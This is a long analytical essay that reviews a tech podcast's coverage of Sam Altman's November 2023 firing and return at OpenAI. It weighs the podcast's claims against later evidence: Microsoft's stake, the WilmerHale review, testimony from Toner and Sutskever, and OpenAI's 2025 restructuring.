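Prince thought there was almost no chance that OpenAI's senior people would still be at Microsoft in three years. He argued that independence and a clear mission had kept them motivated, and that making Office spreadsheets "a bit more clever" would not motivate them. He cited Google's DeepMind laboratory as proof that bureaucracy can hold back even the best researchers.

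He summed up by comparing Microsoft's stake on Friday to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price by a certain date. For example, an investor might pay $10 for the right to buy a $100 share at that price within a year. If the share rises to $160, the investor buys it and makes $50 after the cost of the option. If it falls to $30, the investor doesn't buy it and loses $10. Buying the share itself would have made $60 in the first case and lost $70 in the second, so the investor with the option gives up $10 of gain to avoid $60 of loss.

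Prince said that Microsoft had "roughly" owned such an option on OpenAI. Blue Mountain Eagle's *Prominent tech chief says Microsoft is not the real winner* (2023) quotes him as saying that now, "at best, they own some fraction of the asset itself". The transcript garbles "at best" into "at the end of the year".

The comparison explains why Microsoft might prefer to keep its distance, but it makes Microsoft's position on Friday look better than it was. Microsoft had no right to buy OpenAI at a fixed price, its share of the profits was capped, and the AGI clause excluded what might have become the most valuable product. Microsoft had also invested a large sum, which Bloomberg and most reports at the time put at about $13 billion, not $11 billion.

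A more serious difficulty is that on Friday morning the board already had the power to fire Altman without warning. Microsoft had therefore been in danger all along, and the weekend only made that obvious. Thompson admitted this about his own earlier analysis, writing that such a large commitment to a company not motivated by profit "now seems absurd".

Prince's account of Sunday was probably too bleak as well. Even if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would have kept its licence to the existing models and any money it had not yet paid. Nadella also said in On with Kara Swisher's *Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman* (2023) that the investment gave Microsoft "significant rights" and that the company had the people, computing power and data to carry on by itself.

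### The case that Microsoft had won

McCullough gave neither the other side nor his own view before moving on to Elon Musk's lawsuit against Media Matters. Most commentators disagreed with Prince. Thompson called the result "a phenomenal outcome for Microsoft" and said one could argue that it had acquired OpenAI "for $0 and zero risk of an antitrust lawsuit". Roose called Nadella's offer "a masterstroke", since Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in the short term while Altman's team built new ones that it would own outright. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told TechCentral that Altman might otherwise have gone to Amazon, Google or Apple.

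Investors seemed to agree. Microsoft's shares reached a 52-week high of $378.87, a gain that Jones (2023) reported on Monday afternoon in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*. The shares were therefore worth more than on Friday morning, which counts against Prince's ranking. But the share price reflects all of Microsoft's businesses, and on Monday it also reflected Altman's move, which was not yet final.

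Thompson's "$0" was much too low. In 2026 the technology writer M.G. Siegler estimated that effectively buying OpenAI in late 2023 would have cost $30 billion to $35 billion, which he still considered a very good deal. There was also an antitrust risk. Meyer argued that hiring most of OpenAI's staff would have alarmed regulators because it would arguably have been "a merger of sorts".

Like Prince, SiliconANGLE's *The OpenAI meltdown* (2023), published on Tuesday evening, judged that Microsoft and OpenAI were both worse off than before the firing, because they had put a large lead over their competitors at risk.

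Within hours of that article, OpenAI announced the agreement for Altman's return. Meyer thought it gave Microsoft "the best of both worlds", with more influence over OpenAI and less trouble from regulators. A commentary in The Japan Times called it "very, very good for Microsoft". Prince had written that it was "really hard to see" how Microsoft's position could ever be better than it had been on Friday, a forecast that soon looked wrong. But Meyer liked the outcome partly because Microsoft still held only a minority stake and did not have to absorb OpenAI's staff, and Prince had valued that kind of distance too.

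## After Altman's return: the follow-up episodes and the later evidence

OpenAI announced the agreement for Altman's return only hours after McCullough had published an episode called "The Sam Altman Thing Is Nowhere Near Resolved". He explained in Techmeme Ride Home that Tuesday that he makes only two shows in Thanksgiving week. But the podcast had lost listeners every time he took a break that year, and he had "grown paranoid", so he left something in the feed for each day he was away.

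The SF Compute interview ran on Wednesday. McCullough then reran episodes of his older series, the Internet History Podcast: one on the dotcom bubble, two on the software pioneer Gary Kildall, "the man who could have been Bill Gates", and a long interview with Justin Hall, an early blogger. Anyone who got all their technology news from McCullough would still have thought, by the following Monday, that Altman might end up at Microsoft.

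### The follow-ups, as the show notes list them

No transcript has turned up for any of the later episodes, so the Tech Brew Ride Home show notes are the only evidence of what they covered. The notes for Monday 27 November list nothing about OpenAI. That episode covered Amazon's new office computer and job cuts at ByteDance, and its one item on AI policy was an agreement between the United States, Britain and other countries to make AI "secure by design". McCullough may have mentioned Altman's return in passing, but it was almost a week old by then and he apparently did not give it a separate segment.

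On 28 November McCullough linked to a column by Matt Levine of Bloomberg, "OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit". A week earlier, McCullough had said he thought the board's leverage through the nonprofit had "evaporated". The headline is a fair response to that view, because a charity still controlled the company even though most of the directors had gone. The episode's summary does not mention the column, so he may have given it only a sentence or two.

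Altman was the lead story again on 30 November, the day after he formally resumed the job. The notes for Tech Brew Ride Home's *The Prodigal Son Is Back* list a Bloomberg report on Microsoft's observer role and OpenAI's plans to change its governance, and Altman's interview with The Verge about his firing and rehiring. Altman had written that Sutskever would not be on the board and that the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). No headline in the notes up to 19 December is about the outside directors' reasons for firing Altman, so his side was better represented than theirs.

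The longest treatment came on Saturday 2 December, when McCullough spent 46 minutes going through the crisis "day by day, hour by hour" with Alex Konrad, a journalist at Forbes. The episode was about three times the normal length, and McCullough talked with a reporter rather than reading from published reporting. The notes do not show whether he corrected the order of the weekend's events or said more about the board than he had on 21 November.

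The notes for the 4 December episode link to a Wired story about OpenAI's agreement to buy $51 million of AI chips from a start-up that Altman had backed. It is the only headline in these weeks that raises a possible conflict of interest for Altman, and it does not appear in the episode's summary. On 8 December McCullough asked whether the UK's competition regulator might object to Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. He also recommended an Ars Technica article on the research behind "wild rumors" about an OpenAI project called Q*.

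On the same day, 8 December, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The hiring does not appear in the notes for that day or the following week, although in November McCullough had read out Shear's promise of an investigation.

### Effective accelerationism gets an explanation

In the Tech Brew Ride Home notes for 11 December, McCullough gave some background on effective accelerationism, which he said listeners "might have been hearing about online". Often written e/acc, it is an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes those who urge caution. His source was a New York Times article, "This A.I. Subculture's Motto: Go, Go, Go". The item fitted the rest of the episode, which led with the French start-up Mistral and the arrival of new companies building open-source AI.

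The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, which the show notes for November and December never mention. McCullough could hardly have explained the name without describing effective altruism, so he may have introduced it on air for the first time. If so, listeners first heard of it as something accelerationists opposed, three weeks after newspapers had begun blaming it for the firing.

The show gave the cautious side a little more space later in the month. On 15 December McCullough recommended a Wired article on Sutskever's plan for keeping very capable AI under control. On 19 December he linked to a Bloomberg report headlined "OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases", near the bottom of a list that starts with Google's $700 million settlement over its app store.

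It deserved a higher place, because a board that can stop a release has a milder remedy than dismissing the chief executive. But the power is useful only if the directors know what is about to be released and what safety checks it has passed. The directors who had just left the board later said Altman had failed to keep them informed about this.

### What WilmerHale found

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two members of the new board, chose the law firm and oversaw its work, as OpenAI (2023) announced. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, some with the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary about a page long. It did not publish the report itself, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

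WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the firing. The lawyers also found that the board's statement of 17 November about Altman's candour accurately gave its reasons. If they were right, McCullough was mistaken when he told listeners on 20 November that the statement was misleading.

The summary also counts against McCullough's guess of 21 November that the directors wanted to slow AI down. It says that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", and it rules out concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors and customers. However, McCullough had assumed that the directors were acting in good faith, and Taylor told reporters that the review had reached the same conclusion.

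The lawyers also had an answer to his question about how "blowing up" OpenAI could serve the board's ends. They concluded that the directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

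The summary has limits as evidence, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI decided what to publish. It says the directors acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means only that they were allowed to fire him and did not have to. It also says the directors stopped trusting Altman, but not whether he had lied to them.

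### What the directors said Altman had hidden

Helen Toner answered that question in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Fortune covered. She accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes "outright lying to the board", and gave examples of varying strength.

- **ChatGPT:** Her complaint that the directors heard of the release on Twitter sounds worse than it was, since developers had been able to use the underlying model for more than eight months.
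- **The OpenAI Startup Fund:** Altman owned this investment fund, which carried the company's name, and did not tell the board, though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company replied that he had no personal stake in the fund and that the arrangement was temporary. He gave up ownership in April 2024.
- **Safety processes:** Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety checks that OpenAI had. Toner gave no details in the interview, but this is the most serious charge for a board whose job was to see that AGI was safe.
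- **Toner's own seat:** After she published a research paper that annoyed him, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. Anonymous sources had told journalists that he gave colleagues the false impression that McCauley wanted her out.

Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection. Taylor and Summers also rejected her claims, citing WilmerHale, and wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming". They were describing how he treated the people who took over after his return, which is little evidence of how he had treated the previous board.

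Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, filled in some of the missing detail in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Altman, which draws on dozens of interviews. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* called it the most thorough explanation to date. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, Hagey reports that a director heard by chance in the summer of 2023 that something was odd about the Startup Fund, and that the board took months to establish that Altman owned it.

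She also supports the charge about safety with specific examples. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), the directors found that Altman had misrepresented which improvements to GPT-4 had received safety approval, and that he had not told them about a test Microsoft had run in India. In *The Optimist's Gambit*, an interview on the podcast network TWiT, Hagey adds a cause unrelated to technology, "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board".

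The GPT-4 case makes it hard to separate honesty from safety as neatly as WilmerHale did. If a chief executive falsely tells the board that a product has passed its safety review, the directors may have no objection to the product and no wish to slow anything down, and they can truthfully say they are acting over a loss of trust. But the lie matters so much to them because it was about safety. Sutskever made a similar connection when he accepted that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, although that conduct was setting executives against one another.

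On this evidence, McCullough was right to think that safety had something to do with the firing, but the Atlantic passages he read out gave the wrong idea of its role. They described a faction that wanted to go slowly and a chief executive who wanted to go fast, whereas Toner and Hagey describe directors who had decided they could not supervise Altman, regardless of how fast the company moved.

### Sutskever, Murati and the memo

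McCullough had called Sutskever the "driving force" on thin evidence, but Sutskever has since confirmed much of that account under oath. In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, and he testified again at the trial in Oakland in May 2026.

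Sutskever told the court that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about a year collecting evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he put the evidence into a 52-page memo. He began it with "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and went on to accuse Altman of undermining his executives. He sent the memo only to the independent directors. If Altman had heard about the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear" (quoted by the Marketing AI Institute). Hagey reports that Sutskever sent Toner the documents as self-deleting email attachments.

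Sutskever said that he had "for a long time" discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive when the board fired Altman. Murati supplied material for the memo. According to Hagey, she also told the board directly that Altman's management style had caused years of dysfunction, and that Brockman bypassed her and dealt with Altman. Through a lawyer, Murati denied having approached the board to get Altman fired, and said she had only given feedback that he already knew about.

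McCullough did not mention Murati in either of his live episodes, even though she ran the company for most of the weekend he covered. This left a gap in his account, but few people outside the board could have known about her part in the firing, because the directors felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence came from her. Hao had wondered in November 2023 whether Sutskever was "a central player or just the messenger", and Sutskever now appears to have been both to some degree.

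Toner said that the directors were already talking "pretty seriously" about firing Altman in late October, so McCullough was wrong to suggest that OpenAI's "demo day" in early November was "the match that started the explosion". The conference may have annoyed the directors further.

All this testimony came from Musk's lawsuit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used statements from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman told the court that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Sutskever's memo is less suspect because he wrote it before Musk sued, but it is still his case against his boss and relies partly on what a colleague had told him.

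### The plan that the board did have

McCullough took the approach to Anthropic as a sign that the directors "had some sort of a plan". Hagey's book describes a plan that did not involve Anthropic. The directors had counted on Murati to keep the staff calm while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Instead she helped lead the revolt, and within two days the board was offering the job to outsiders.

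Sutskever and Toner disagree about what happened next. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled that the other directors favoured a merger with Anthropic and that he did not. Toner publicly denied that she had set up the call with Anthropic or that anyone else on the board had supported the idea. Both had a reason to disown a proposal that would have handed OpenAI to a competitor, and neither has said anything to suggest that the directors discussed it before they fired Altman.

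### What became of Microsoft's position

In July 2024, Microsoft gave up the observer seat that McCullough had reported on 30 November. Regulators in several countries were examining its ties to OpenAI at the time, and Microsoft said the new board had made enough progress for it to leave. The British inquiry that McCullough had mentioned on 8 December ended in March 2025, when the regulator decided it could not treat the partnership as a merger because Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI.

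In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion, in place of its capped share of the profits. The stake was worth some ten times what it had invested, although Matthew Prince had found it "really hard to see" how Microsoft could ever be better off than on the morning before the firing.

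The same agreement greatly weakened the AGI clause. OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had built AGI, because a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any such announcement. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would now run until 2032 and cover models made after AGI was reached. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. After the new terms of 2026, the board no longer had a way to cut Microsoft off, a possibility McCullough had raised three days before the firing.
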